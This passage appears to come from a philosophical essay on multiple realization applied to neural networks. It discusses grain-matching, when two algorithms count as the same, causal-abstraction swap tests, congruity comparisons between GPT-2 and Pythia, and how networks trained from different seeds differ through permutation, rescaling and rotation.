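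In *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, Aizawa and Gillett describe some of the variation within V1. The arrangement of cells tuned to different line orientations differs between animals of the same species. The columns of cells that respond mainly to one eye vary in size among normal macaques. Even in one adult animal, some of the tiny spines through which neurons receive signals appear or disappear over a few months. Aizawa and Gillett note that Bechtel and Mundale themselves mention differences between individual brains.

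It is harder to say whether such differences matter. Aizawa and Gillett concede that ideally we would connect the differences to the causal powers of neurons, and those powers to a particular cognitive ability, but that neuroscience can't yet do this. Until it can, Polger and Shapiro could reasonably call the differences variation within a kind.

Aizawa and Gillett also argue that Bechtel and Mundale rely on an unstated premise, that multiple realization would make neuroscience useless to psychology. Without it, evidence that neuroscience helps psychology wouldn't count against multiple realization. They think the premise is false, and cite Brian Keeley's work on electric fish. These fish separately evolved ways to keep their electrical signals from jamming one another. The mechanisms differ, but research on the mechanisms and research on the behaviour still constrain each other. So even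 if Bechtel and Mundale are right that psychologists should study brains, as McGrath and Russin also hold, a mental state could still have more than one kind of realizer.

In *Testing multiple realizability* (2002), Sungsu Kim objected that the brain maps are the wrong evidence because they compare homologous structures, which species inherited from a common ancestor. Kim argued that the relevant traits are homoplasious, meaning that they resemble each other but did not come from a common ancestor. If separate lineages repeatedly evolve the same structure for the same job, multiple realization looks less likely. Weiskopf's example of horseshoe crabs and mammals, which sharpen visual contrast with different mechanisms, supports multiple realization.

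Mark Couch (2004), in *A Defense of Bechtel and Mundale*, replied that their evidence is relevant. He has a point, because common ancestry doesn't guarantee that a structure keeps its function, as the human arm and the bat's wing show. Finding that a brain area keeps both its structure and its function across species is therefore informative. But Brodmann's 55 species were all mammals, so his map is not evidence that a hungry octopus and a hungry human have corresponding brain areas. Bechtel and Mundale's argument needs that correspondence when it describes both levels coarsely.

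By Kim's standard, two networks trained from separate random starts are better evidence than brain areas in related mammals, because neither network inherits its weights from the other. They aren't fully independent, since they may share training data and architecture. A network and a further-trained copy of it would be closer to a homology.

### Can grains be matched?

This leaves open what it means for a mental description and a neural one to have the same grain. In another blog post, *What is “the grain problem”?*, Aizawa says the idea makes sense within psychology. Colour vision is a kind of vision, and vision with three types of colour receptor is a kind of colour vision, so each description is finer than the one before. It is unclear what the matching series for brains would be. "Brain, visual cortex, V1" doesn't match, because V1 is a part of the visual cortex, not a kind of visual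 cortex.

Brandon Towl suggested in a comment that a coarse brain state might be an abstract property of a network of neurons, such as a code spread across a population of cells. Individual cells and connections can vary a good deal while the statistics of the population stay much the same. The philosopher Pete Mandik proposed two parallel series of descriptions, each running from coarse to fine. The psychological series goes from seeing to identifying objects to identifying them by colour. The neural series goes from processing beyond the retina to processing in one visual pathway to processing in area V4. Aizawa accepted that this made some sense, but replied that it doesn't go far enough, because Bechtel and Mundale need a series of neural descriptions that runs from coarse enough to group humans with octopuses to fine enough to pick out one person at one moment.

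John Zerilli, in *Multiple realization and the commensurability of taxonomies*, argues that Bechtel and Mundale's requirement is impossible to follow. He also thinks it misleadingly suggests that anyone who did follow it would almost certainly find that mental kinds are brain kinds. In his view, a claim of multiple realization needs a principled way to decide which differences between individual cases matter. He reads Shapiro's test of causal relevance as an attempt to provide one.

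The waiter's corkscrew and the winged corkscrew pass Polger and Shapiro's test of relevance, but a strict demand for equal grain seems to rule them out as multiple realization. Described coarsely, both remove corks with a screw and leverage, so they share one function and one mechanism. In a finer description the mechanisms differ, since one has a single lever and the other has two arms, but so do the functions, because one draws the cork when the user lifts a handle and the other when the user presses two arms down. We get one function with two mechanisms only if we describe the function more coarsely than the mechanism.

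Colour causes a different problem for grain-matching. A fine description of corkscrews separates red handles from blue ones, but even the finest description of how corks come out will contain no matching difference. We therefore get a one-to-one mapping only if we first set colour aside as irrelevant. This requires a test of relevance, which supports Zerilli's view that relevance is separate from grain.

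Rupert (2022), in *Mixed-grain Property Collaboration*, doubts that there are neat levels to compare, because scientific models mix scales. A model of which birds live where may include chance movements over a few metres, preferences for certain habitats over hundreds of kilometres and the climate of most of a continent. In another example, which Rupert takes from a 2016 paper by Bechtel, researchers who had modelled a rhythm inside single neurons added equations for the influence of other neurons, without treating these as a higher level. Rupert concludes that philosophers should stop describing such cases as multiple realization and call the properties "multiply explainable" instead.

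Mixed models make it harder to assign a single grain to a whole science, but they don't justify every mismatch. Bechtel and Mundale's objection still applies when someone groups minds by what all animals have in common but separates brains by what is unique to each individual.

### A ladder of descriptions

The choice of grain is unusually open for trained networks, because the same network can be described by anything from its outputs to its individual weights. The table lists five ways, from coarse to fine, to describe imaginary networks that receive four numbers and return the largest. Each row after the first gives two networks that match on every row above it but differ on that one.

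| Rung | What the description records | Two networks that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Task function | The output for every input | One returns the largest number, the other the smallest |
| Abstract strategy | The general plan | One repeatedly compares two numbers and drops the smaller; the other counts how many rivals each number beats |
| Individual steps | Each operation and its order | One holds a knockout, with two first-round comparisons and a final; the other compares each new number with the largest so far |
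| Shape of the representations | The pattern of activity that encodes each number | One uses the activity of a single unit; the other uses the difference between two units |
| Weights | Every weight | One is a copy of the other with two units swapped |

There is room for more rungs. If r(x) is x when x is positive and zero otherwise, as in the common type of unit mentioned earlier, a network can find the larger of a and b in either of these ways:

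a + r(b − a)

½(a + b) + ½r(a − b) + ½r(b − a)

For 3 and 5, both formulas give 5. Two knockout networks that use different formulas take the same steps if "find the larger of two numbers" counts as one step, but different steps if every addition and every r counts as a step.

Suppose that training produces one knockout network and one that keeps track of the largest number so far. Comparing task functions with individual steps gives one function with two realizers. Comparing task functions with abstract strategies gives only one realizer, because both networks repeatedly drop the smaller of two numbers. We can equally treat that strategy as the shared kind, and it then has two realizers. But if the shared kind is a particular sequence of steps, the two networks no longer share a kind, and the claim of multiple realization fails. Comparing task functions with weights makes even the copy with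 two swapped units a new realizer. All these verdicts rest on the same facts about the networks. The dispute over modular addition is partly about which levels of description to compare.

Whether we can settle the matter by requiring both levels to have the same grain depends on what "the same grain" means. It might mean that both descriptions sort the networks into the same groups. In that case the mapping between the levels is one-to-one by definition, and no experiment could find multiple realization. Chandaria and colleagues assume that networks with identical implementations also have identical algorithms and task functions, so moving up from the weights can merge groups but never divide them. If a move up merges any groups, the two levels differ in grain in this sense.

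"The same grain" might instead mean that neither description is finer than the other. The individual steps and the shape of the representations fit this meaning, although the table puts one below the other. Two knockout networks can take the same steps but encode numbers differently, while a knockout network and one that tracks the largest number so far take different steps but can encode numbers alike. The two descriptions therefore don't match one to one, so equal grain in this sense doesn't rule out multiple realization, although in the other sense it does so automatically.

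There are better reasons to avoid the lowest level of description. A complete list of a network's weight matrices could pass for an algorithm, with each multiplication as a step. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) rejects this as uninformative, because an algorithm should be a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that carry it out. On that view, networks with different weights run different algorithms only if the difference also appears in some much shorter description.

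The middle rungs are difficult because a network, like a brain, doesn't come divided into parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that obvious components such as individual neurons and weights often have no clear functional role, so researchers increasingly look for coarser or more spread-out parts. They then have to use function to decide where each part begins and ends, much as neuroscientists do, and this raises Aizawa's worry about circularity again. If a circuit is defined as whatever finds the larger of two numbers, finding one in each of two networks is no evidence that the networks are built alike.

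Even one network may not have a unique description at a given level. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a 2025 paper on whether explanations of a network's computation are unique, reports experiments in which several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour and a single circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network's internal states in causal tests. Two researchers could therefore assign different algorithms to the same network, and a difference found between two networks might come only from the choice of description.

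*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to compare networks without first naming the strategy or the steps each one uses. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and estimates this from the similarity of the networks' representations. Researchers using this method still have to decide which implementations count as equivalent.

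Bechtel and Mundale's point about purpose is more useful here than their demand for equal grain. An engineer who only wants to replace one network with another needs them to have the same task function. An engineer who has repaired a fault in one network and wants to know whether the same repair will work in the other also needs to know how the two networks carry out the task. A repair that changes the activity of a single unit encoding a number may well fail in a network that encodes the number as the difference between two units' activities, even if both networks go through the same steps.

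## What it takes for two networks to run the same algorithm

Polger and Shapiro's recipe can sort networks by algorithm only if there is a standard for when two algorithms are the same. As the ladder of descriptions showed, two algorithms can easily count as the same at one level of detail and different at another. Computer scientists have looked for such a standard for ordinary programs, which should be easier because the programmer has written down every step.

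### Euclid's algorithm and a pile of exams

Ann's and Bob's merge sorts intuitively count as the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore asked for a formal definition that captures such judgments, but Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that none exists.

Their main example is Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest number that divides two others. The modern version uses division. For 48 and 18, it finds the remainder of 48 divided by 18, which is 12, then the remainder of 18 divided by 12, which is 6. Since 6 divides 12 exactly, the answer is 6. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so 48 and 18 become 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6. This is slower, but a child who hasn't learned division can do it. Most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm,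 along with a third that replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number. Since 48 is 6 away from 54, which is three times 18, this version reaches 6 without producing 12. On some inputs it shares no intermediate state with the division version.

Describing the programs in more detail doesn't settle whether they are the same. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. If it represents numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, and the first two versions can become the same program. One could fairly describe that program as either version, although Chandaria and colleagues assume that identical implementations have identical algorithms. A list of a network's weights is at least as low-level as a Turing machine program, so it may not settle the question either.

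Whether two methods count as the same algorithm also depends on what someone wants the algorithm for. Suppose one program's output is another program's input. We could run the first program, store its output and then run the second, or we could start the second program and rerun the first whenever the second needs another character. Storing the output is faster, but rerunning the first program takes much less memory. A programmer whose computer has very little memory will call these different algorithms, while someone with plenty may consider the difference an implementation detail.

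Even for one person with one purpose, being the same algorithm may not be an equivalence relation, which a formal definition would require. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into stacks of a few papers, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the stacks. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to create a new algorithm. But if every stack contains one paper, the method is merge sort, and if one stack contains all the papers, it is insertion sort, which is a different algorithm. A series of small changes that each seem to preserve the algorithm therefore turns one into the other. If each change did preserve it and sameness were an equivalence relation, merge sort and insertion sort would be the same algorithm.

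This rules out an all-purpose definition, but we can still say that merge sort and insertion sort are different, just as we can tell a bald man from a hairy one without knowing how many hairs make the difference. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Noson Yanofsky tried to define algorithms as classes of equivalent programs, but accepted that whether two programs are the same is partly subjective. The practical lesson for networks is close to Bechtel and Mundale's. A claim that two networks run different algorithms needs a stated purpose for the comparison, and it is safest when the difference is large.

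### Same steps, same costs

Zenon Pylyshyn wanted a stricter standard for psychology. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also go through the same intermediate states. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, he explains that strong equivalence depends on a system's functional architecture, the basic operations available to it. A system runs an algorithm directly only if it has a basic operation to match each of the algorithm's steps. If it has to combine several operations to imitate one step, it is emulating another machine, and the emulated machine runs the algorithm. For example, a machine that stores symbols in a line on a tape can't directly run an algorithm that looks symbols up by name.

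The networks described earlier, which return the largest of four numbers, have weighted sums and the function r as their basic operations. They have to use these to find the larger of two numbers, with a formula such as a + r(b − a). On Pylyshyn's account, a knockout network emulates a machine that can compare two numbers in one step. To apply strong equivalence, we have to say which operations we are treating as basic, but its definition doesn't determine whether we should take that machine or the sums and r's as the architecture.

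Pylyshyn thought that evidence could narrow the choice of basic operations, because an operation isn't basic if people go through intermediate states while performing it. Psychologists have looked for such states by asking people to think aloud and by tracking their eye movements. Mistakes can also reveal them. To explain seemingly random slips in children's subtraction, researchers had to assume many very detailed sub-procedures. Such evidence can show that an operation has parts, but failing to find parts doesn't rule them out.

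Another source of evidence is how much time and other resources a computation uses. Pylyshyn proposed a standard called complexity equivalence, which he linked to measures such as reaction time and the attention a task demands. He thought it was perhaps somewhat weaker than the ordinary idea of "the same algorithm". It would easily separate bubble sort from merge sort, but it is less useful for networks because an ordinary network does the same amount of arithmetic for every input of a given size, so it takes no longer on a hard problem than on an easy one.

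*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* is more sceptical about this kind of evidence, even in humans. It argues that processing times and verbal reports can't help us choose between computational models unless the states in those models correlate with types of brain state. If so, McGrath and Russin are right that psychologists can't ignore the realizers. Multiple realization could still be true, because the correlations might hold within each species but differ between species, and the same could be true of networks.

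### Two meanings of "abstract"

Many philosophers think computation obviously has multiple realizers because algorithms are abstract. Polger and Shapiro (2023) reply that "abstract" has two meanings, and that only one makes multiple realization automatic.

In one sense, a computation is a mathematical object. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, so no physical machine is literally a Turing machine. A physical machine can only correspond to one under some mapping between their states. If almost any mapping is allowed, indefinitely many systems correspond to the same computation, so it has multiple realizers whatever those systems are like. Putnam concluded in 1988 that any physical system realizes any finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states), and he came to see this as a reason to give up his own theory.

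In the other sense, a computation is a physical process described with some of the detail left out. Leaving out detail doesn't give the process more realizers. Physicists leave out a lot when they describe a ball rolling down a slope, but they don't infer from this that rolling has multiple realizers. Whether several kinds of thing can carry out a process depends on the process itself, and the physical constraints may be tight.

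Polger and Shapiro make a similar criticism of Fodor's example of money. In its simplest form, Gresham's law applies to worn or shaved coins. People spend the light coins and save the heavy ones, so the law depends on physical details of the kind Fodor thought economists could ignore. Polger and Shapiro grant, though, that the law can hold in various ways, which is much of what Fodor wanted.

The two senses are easy to confuse for networks because weights are already numbers. "This network runs the knockout algorithm" might mean only that some mapping pairs the network's states with the algorithm's, which would not be much of a discovery. Or it might mean, more significantly, that the network's own processing goes through the algorithm's steps, along with other details that the description leaves out.

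### Swapping a value between two runs

Causal abstraction is an attempt to test the second claim. The abstraction holds when changing something inside the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm.

Given 3, 5, 2 and 4, the knockout algorithm picks 5 and 4 as first-round winners and returns 5. Given 1, 6, 9 and 7, it picks 6 and 9 and returns 9. If we run it on the first list but replace the second winner, 4, with the 9 from the other run, the final is between 5 and 9. The algorithm then returns 9, although 9 is not in the first list.

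To test a network this way, researchers find the activity they think encodes the second winner. They record it while the network processes the second list, then insert it while the network processes the first. If they are right about the algorithm and the location, the network should return 9. A network that compares each new number with the largest so far never separately computes the larger of the last two numbers, so it has no such value to replace.

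Some swaps are less informative. Both kinds of network begin by finding the larger of the first two numbers, so if we replace that value with the 6 from the other run, both should return 6. Researchers therefore try many swaps and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. This figure is known as interchange intervention accuracy, but we will call it swap accuracy.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the formal theory and illustrates it with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is therefore yes for AABB and ABCD, but no for AABC. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Someone who builds a network by hand to run this algorithm knows where each result is, but looking at a trained network's weights gives no insight into whether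 it uses the algorithm at all.

Researchers then need an alignment map, which translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables and back. The simplest kind assigns each variable its own units. A linear map allows a variable to be spread across many units, as when a network encodes a number as the difference between two units' activities. A non-linear map can be much more complicated, and may itself be a neural network. Researchers can train the map to make as many swaps as possible succeed.

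### When too many algorithms fit

The finding in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several circuits and algorithms can fit one network came from very small networks, which Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained on logical tasks. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to compute it from simpler logical operations, including these:

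(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

When a and b are both 1, both bracketed parts equal 1 in the first formula and 0 in the second, so the algorithms have different intermediate values.

The network was small enough for the team to try every set of units. They tested only two candidate algorithms, and each achieved perfect swap accuracy in more than one place in the network. To find the multiple circuits, the team started from the network instead of a candidate algorithm and looked for parts that could compute XOR without the rest.

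Differences of grain can't explain this result away, because the team held the behaviour and the type of explanation fixed. The size of the task may be part of the explanation, since XOR has only four possible inputs and a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. A network could also contain two algorithms. Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that a network could run two circuits side by side and average their outputs.

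Showing that two networks fit different algorithms is therefore not enough to establish multiple realization. If one network fits a knockout and another fits the algorithm that tracks the largest number so far, the networks may still be alike, because each might fit the other algorithm just as well. To meet the recipe's condition (ii), which requires S2 to put the networks in different kinds, researchers also need to show that at least one of the algorithms fits only one of the networks.

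Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, if the alignment map can be as complicated as we like. The theorem requires some fairly mild assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences and digital images are. No layer may lose information about the input, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network also needs enough units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

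The theorem is less surprising once we see that the map can supply values the network never computed. If no layer loses information, the activity in any layer is enough to identify the input, so the map can look up the intermediate value the algorithm would have had for that input. After a swap, the map has to translate the new values back into network activity, and it can select activity that leads to the output the algorithm requires. A network that tracks the largest number so far could therefore pass as a knockout network.

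A theorem that such a map exists doesn't show that it can be found with limited data, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps and tested them on held-out examples. Their first network had three layers and performed hierarchical equality. With linear maps, swap accuracy for the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, but with non-linear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complicated map achieved over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights. For one algorithm, which copies the first object and does the rest in a single step, accuracy stayed at around 50% with every type of map. Further experiments suggested that the network contained the necessary information but the maps were too small to make this algorithm fit.

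The second task was indirect-object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The team used four Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the two larger models had learned the task, yet non-linear maps achieved 100% swap accuracy on untrained models of every size.

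The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start of training, but simpler maps succeeded only later, and a linear map came close to perfect only when training was complete. If a simple map works on a trained network but fails on an untrained one, training must have changed something that matters to the algorithm. This suggests restricting the map's complexity and repeating the search on untrained networks as safeguards.

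Sutter and colleagues doubt that there is a principled way to choose the restriction. Networks seem to encode some information non-linearly, so a linear map could miss an algorithm that a network runs. But with unrestricted maps, every network that performed a task would count as running every algorithm for it. No two of these networks would differ in algorithm, which would make the question of multiple realization pointless, for much the same reason that Putnam gave up his theory.

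### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva prove that if researchers can choose any level of description, two networks with the same outputs always share an algorithm, because both fit the one-step algorithm "compute the answer". So they compare interpretations, which are algorithms described at a particular level of detail, and count two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks implement both.

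Nobody can list all those networks, so their test relies on samples. It has four steps:

1. Make two variants of each network by changing things that shouldn't affect its interpretation.
2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their internal activity. The distance between two variants depends on how well a linear transformation can turn one's activity into the other's, in both directions.
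3. Check whether a variant of the first network is at least as close to the other variant of that network as to a variant of the second network. If so, add one point. Then do the same starting from the second network.
4. Repeat for n rounds and add up the points to get s.

The score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds give a maximum of 20 points. If the two networks have the same interpretation, a variant should be closer to its own sibling only about half the time, which gives about 10 points and a score near 1. If variants are always closer to their siblings, the total is 20 points and the score is 0. A total of 15 points gives a score of 0.5.

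Sun and Toneva also prove when similar activity is good evidence of a similar interpretation. Their bound has roughly this form:

difference between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between representations + error terms

Each κ is the greatest distance between any two networks that implement the same interpretation. If an interpretation is so loose that very different networks implement it, its κ is large, and the bound gives little information even when two networks' representations are nearly identical.

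Sun and Toneva tried the test on a task where they already knew the answer. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list and then check properties such as whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. One of these replaces each number with a count of how many numbers in the list are smaller, then checks whether any two counts are equal.

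They turned each algorithm into a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, and trained 100 variants of it. The variants had between two and six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. They trained each variant to respond to swaps as the original did, so that it would keep the same algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, which is a good result for the test because the architectures varied so much within each set of variants. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the other two. This fits the ladder of descriptions, since the sorting algorithms share a strategy but differ in their individual steps. We can't use the score to decide whether they are one algorithm or four, because that still depends on the rung we choose.

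The six algorithms may not compute quite the same function. As Sun and Toneva describe it, one of the sorting algorithms checks that the differences between neighbouring numbers are all equal. This check would also accept a list of ten identical numbers, where every difference is 0. Such lists are extremely rare, so accepting them would have had little effect on accuracy.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva next applied the test to language models that nobody had built to follow a known algorithm. They chose indirect-object identification because earlier researchers had studied how two families of models perform it. They report that Merullo and colleagues (2024) found the same circuit in the small and medium versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that Pythia models of different sizes also share a circuit, but not the one in GPT-2. The larger Pythia models use more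 components, but the algorithm seems to stay the same.

The models in the new comparison had between 85 million and 2.9 billion weights. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each and compared their activity on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the families. They couldn't explain why the Pythia model with 160 million weights was unusually similar to GPT-2 medium, or why the one with 410 million was unusually similar to GPT-2 small.

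The averages agree with the circuit studies, but GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in architecture and training data, and either difference could make their internal activity differ even if they used the same algorithm. Applying the test to a task that both families perform with the same circuit would help tell these explanations apart. If congruity between the families were still low, the test would be detecting family resemblance.

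Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word or punctuation mark in ordinary text with how it labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. Congruity across all predictions was 0.48. They used this as a baseline and found significantly higher scores for closing brackets and for punctuation at the ends of sentences, which they had expected to depend more on grammar. This experiment is too different from the sorting one to compare 0.48 directly with the 0.43 for the sorting algorithms. Still, a score of about 0.4 or 0.5 isn't enough to conclude that two networks partly share an algorithm.

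### Where the variants come from

The test needs variants that keep the original network's algorithm, and making them seems to require knowing beforehand which parts of the network matter to that algorithm. For the language models, Sun and Toneva altered only attention heads (components that move information between words) outside the circuits they had identified. They replaced each chosen head's output with what it would have been if the two names in the sentence had been swapped.

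The choice of what to alter can change the test's result. If the alterations were tiny, siblings would be almost identical and always closer to each other than to another network, so any two separately trained networks would score 0. Larger alterations would move siblings further apart and could raise the score. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level at which the test compares interpretations depends entirely on how researchers make the variants.

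The test in effect quantifies condition (iv) of the recipe by comparing the difference between two networks with the variation among networks of one kind. Whoever makes the variants decides how much variation that kind allows.

This doesn't make the test circular in a way that guarantees its answer. Researchers can find out whether a head matters by altering it and checking the network's output, without knowing what algorithm the network uses. They can do this for each network separately, and the procedure doesn't ensure that two networks will turn out alike or different. So the high scores within each family, which come from separately trained models of different sizes, are informative.

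But the success with lists of numbers supports the language-model results less than it first appears to. In the list experiment, the variants were newly trained networks with many different architectures, so they covered a wide range of ways to implement one algorithm. The language-model variants were altered copies of a single network, with the same weights and most of the same quirks. Two networks might use the same steps but encode the intermediate values in ways that no linear transformation can match. Altered copies of each network would then resemble one another much more than they resembled the other network, and the test would wrongly indicate that the two networks used different algorithms.

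## Networks that differ in seed or width

Anyone who compares two trained networks has to decide which differences to ignore. They can identify some of these by algebra alone, which is easy to see in a network with two hidden units.

### Several ways to compute |x|

The network takes a number x and returns |x|, its size without the sign. Its units use the function r from earlier, which programmers call ReLU:

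|x| = r(x) + r(−x)

Given 3, the units produce 3 and 0. Given −3, they produce 0 and 3. The output is 3 both times. Each of these changes leaves the output the same for every x:

- swapping the units: r(−x) + r(x)
- rescaling a unit: ½r(2x) + r(−x)
- splitting a unit: ½r(x) + ½r(x) + r(−x)

The first two are simple cases of the reordering and rescaling described earlier. A layer with n units can be ordered in n! ways, or about 10¹⁵⁸ for a hundred units. Rescaling works with any positive number, not just 2, so every unit has infinitely many equivalent versions. Splitting replaces a unit with two half-strength copies, which makes the network wider.

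Suppose S1 groups networks by task function, so all of these belong together. S2 could then separate the swapped network from the original only by which unit is listed first. The order of the units has nothing to do with how the networks produce |x|, so the swap fails Polger and Shapiro's condition (iii), just as giving a corkscrew a red handle does.

The rescaled network is less clear-cut, because weights do help produce the output. Doubling only the unit's input weight would make the network return 6 when given 3. But the output depends only on the product of the two weights, which is 1 in both networks. An S2 that sorts networks by input weight relies on a difference that the output weight cancels, so rescaling also seems to fail condition (iii).

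Rescaling can still matter for other purposes. If someone records an activity of 3 in the original unit and inserts it into the rescaled one, the output is 1.5 instead of 3. The two networks would also learn differently, because in a small training step the product of the weights changes in proportion to the sum of their squares, which is 1² + 1² = 2 in the original and 2² + (½)² = 4.25 after rescaling. A researcher who sorts networks by how they learn might have good reason to separate them. This fits Polger and Shapiro's view that the answer may depend on which sciences one is comparing.

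The split network responds differently to damage. If we silence the original network's unit for positive numbers, the network returns 0 when given 3. If we silence one of the two copies of that unit in the split network, it returns 1.5. The number of copies is therefore relevant to how the network produces |x|, so the change arguably meets condition (iii). But it fails condition (iv), because an extra copy of a part is much like an extra feather in a crow's wing.

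A different formula needs only one hidden unit:

|x| = 2r(x) − x

For x = 3 this gives 6 − 3 = 3, and for x = −3 it gives 0 + 3 = 3. The network needs a direct path that carries x from the input to the output. Without one, it would have to build −x out of hidden units, as r(−x) − r(x). The formula would then be 2r(x) + r(−x) − r(x), and merging the two copies of r(x) would give back the original network.

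With a direct path, the network seems to use a different method. The original handles positive and negative numbers separately and adds the results. The new one flips the sign of every number, then corrects the positive ones by adding twice their value. If we silence r(x) and enter 3, the original returns 0 and the new network returns −3. Reordering, rescaling and splitting can't turn one into the other. If S2 sorts networks by their individual steps, this pair arguably meets all four conditions. On a coarser description, both networks use the same method, which is to bend a straight line at zero. I would call them different algorithms for predicting the effects of damage, but the difference is small enough that a reasonable person could disagree.

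### Rotated representations

Every transformer has a direct path of this sort, called the residual stream. It is a list of numbers that runs from the input to the output, and each layer adds its results to it. Later layers take weighted sums of these numbers. This allows another change that does not affect the output.

Suppose one network stores a quantity q in two numbers as (q, 0), and another stores it as (0.6q, 0.8q). The first stores 5 as (5, 0), and the second stores it as (3, 4). The second network's points are the first network's points rotated around the origin. The first network recovers q with the weights 1 and 0. The second uses the weights 0.6 and 0.8, which give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Every later step therefore receives the same value in both networks. But applying the first network's weights to the second network's activity gives 3.

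A layer of r units can't rotate so freely, because r acts on each unit separately. For example, no fixed weighted sum of r(a) and r(b) equals r(a − b) for every a and b.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) investigated how much of the difference between seeds is rotation, using two kinds of transformer. One had two layers and about 104,000 weights, and learned to track how deeply brackets were nested and whether they matched. The other was Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million weights, which McCann compared across nine seeds.

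McCann used sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list and then reconstruct the activity from that description. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activity scores 0. When McCann trained an autoencoder on one seed and applied it to another, the score was below 0 throughout the interior of the small model and in most of Pythia. McCann then found the rotation that best aligned the two seeds' activity on a single batch of data. Applying this rotation raised the scores to 0.97–0.99 in the small model and 0.85–0.99 in Pythia. The rotations were large, and in Pythia they were as far from no rotation as randomly chosen ones would be.

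Some of McCann's own results cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that seeds share the same features up to a rotation. The small model's autoencoder also scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on random noise with the same average and correlations as real activity. So a high score requires little more than matching those statistics, which a good rotation would do even if the individual features didn't match.

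A more direct test is whether a feature is active on the same words in both seeds. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, but much of the difference between the seeds remained.

Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotation. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia seed, the autoencoders' features pointed in similar directions without any rotation. The average best match was above 0.9 in the middle layers, on a scale where 1 means identical. Pythia-70m's residual stream has 512 numbers, so the best match between randomly rotated features should be only about 0.2. McCann explains this by saying that the part of the autoencoder that rebuilds the activity matches across seeds while the part that reads it doesn't, but rotating the activity should affect both. The autoencoders may have started training with the same random values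 and stayed close to them, in which case the match would be little evidence about Pythia.

McCann also compared the weights of four pairs of small models, after searching for the combination of reordering, rescaling and rotation that aligned them best. Behaviour was nearly identical in three of the pairs, but the largest average squared difference in any set of weights was still at least 0.26. McCann's threshold for a match was 0.001. The seeds also relied on their components to different degrees. When McCann replaced each of ten components with its average output, the increases in error had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 between seeds. A better search might have found a closer alignment, but on this evidence the seeds differ in more than their coordinates.

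### Attention heads that fail to reappear

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of rotation by comparing what attention heads attend to. For each word in a text, a head scores that word and every earlier one, and the scores determine how much information it takes from each. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change these scores if the weights that read it rotate too. Each score is for a pair of words, so researchers can compare the scores directly between networks.

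The team trained GPT-style models in 26 configurations, with between two and twelve layers. They trained each of the smaller configurations 50 times with different seeds, and each twelve-layer one five times. They then measured how reliably each head had a counterpart in the other runs:

stability of a head = average, over the other runs, of its similarity to the best-matching head in the same layer

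The formula uses each head's best match, so reordering the heads doesn't affect their stability. If networks trained from different seeds differed only in the order of their heads, every head would have a stability of 1.

Many heads fell well short. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.7 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and the dip was larger in deeper models. Letting heads match heads in other layers raised the scores only slightly, and longer prompts lowered them.

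This is strong evidence against treating all seed differences as relabelling. It is weaker evidence that the early layers are really more alike across seeds than the middle ones. Heads in the early and late layers also resembled other heads in their own layer, which makes a good match easy to find.

Two networks can also get a low score even though they work the same way. A single head in one network might perform two functions that are split between two heads in the other. None of these heads would then have a close match, although the two layers might do the same thing overall. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, to which all the heads contribute, was consistently more stable than the heads. They measured the residual stream with a metric that ignores rotation and the heads with a different metric, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Still, the result suggests that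 different sets of heads can add up to similar totals.

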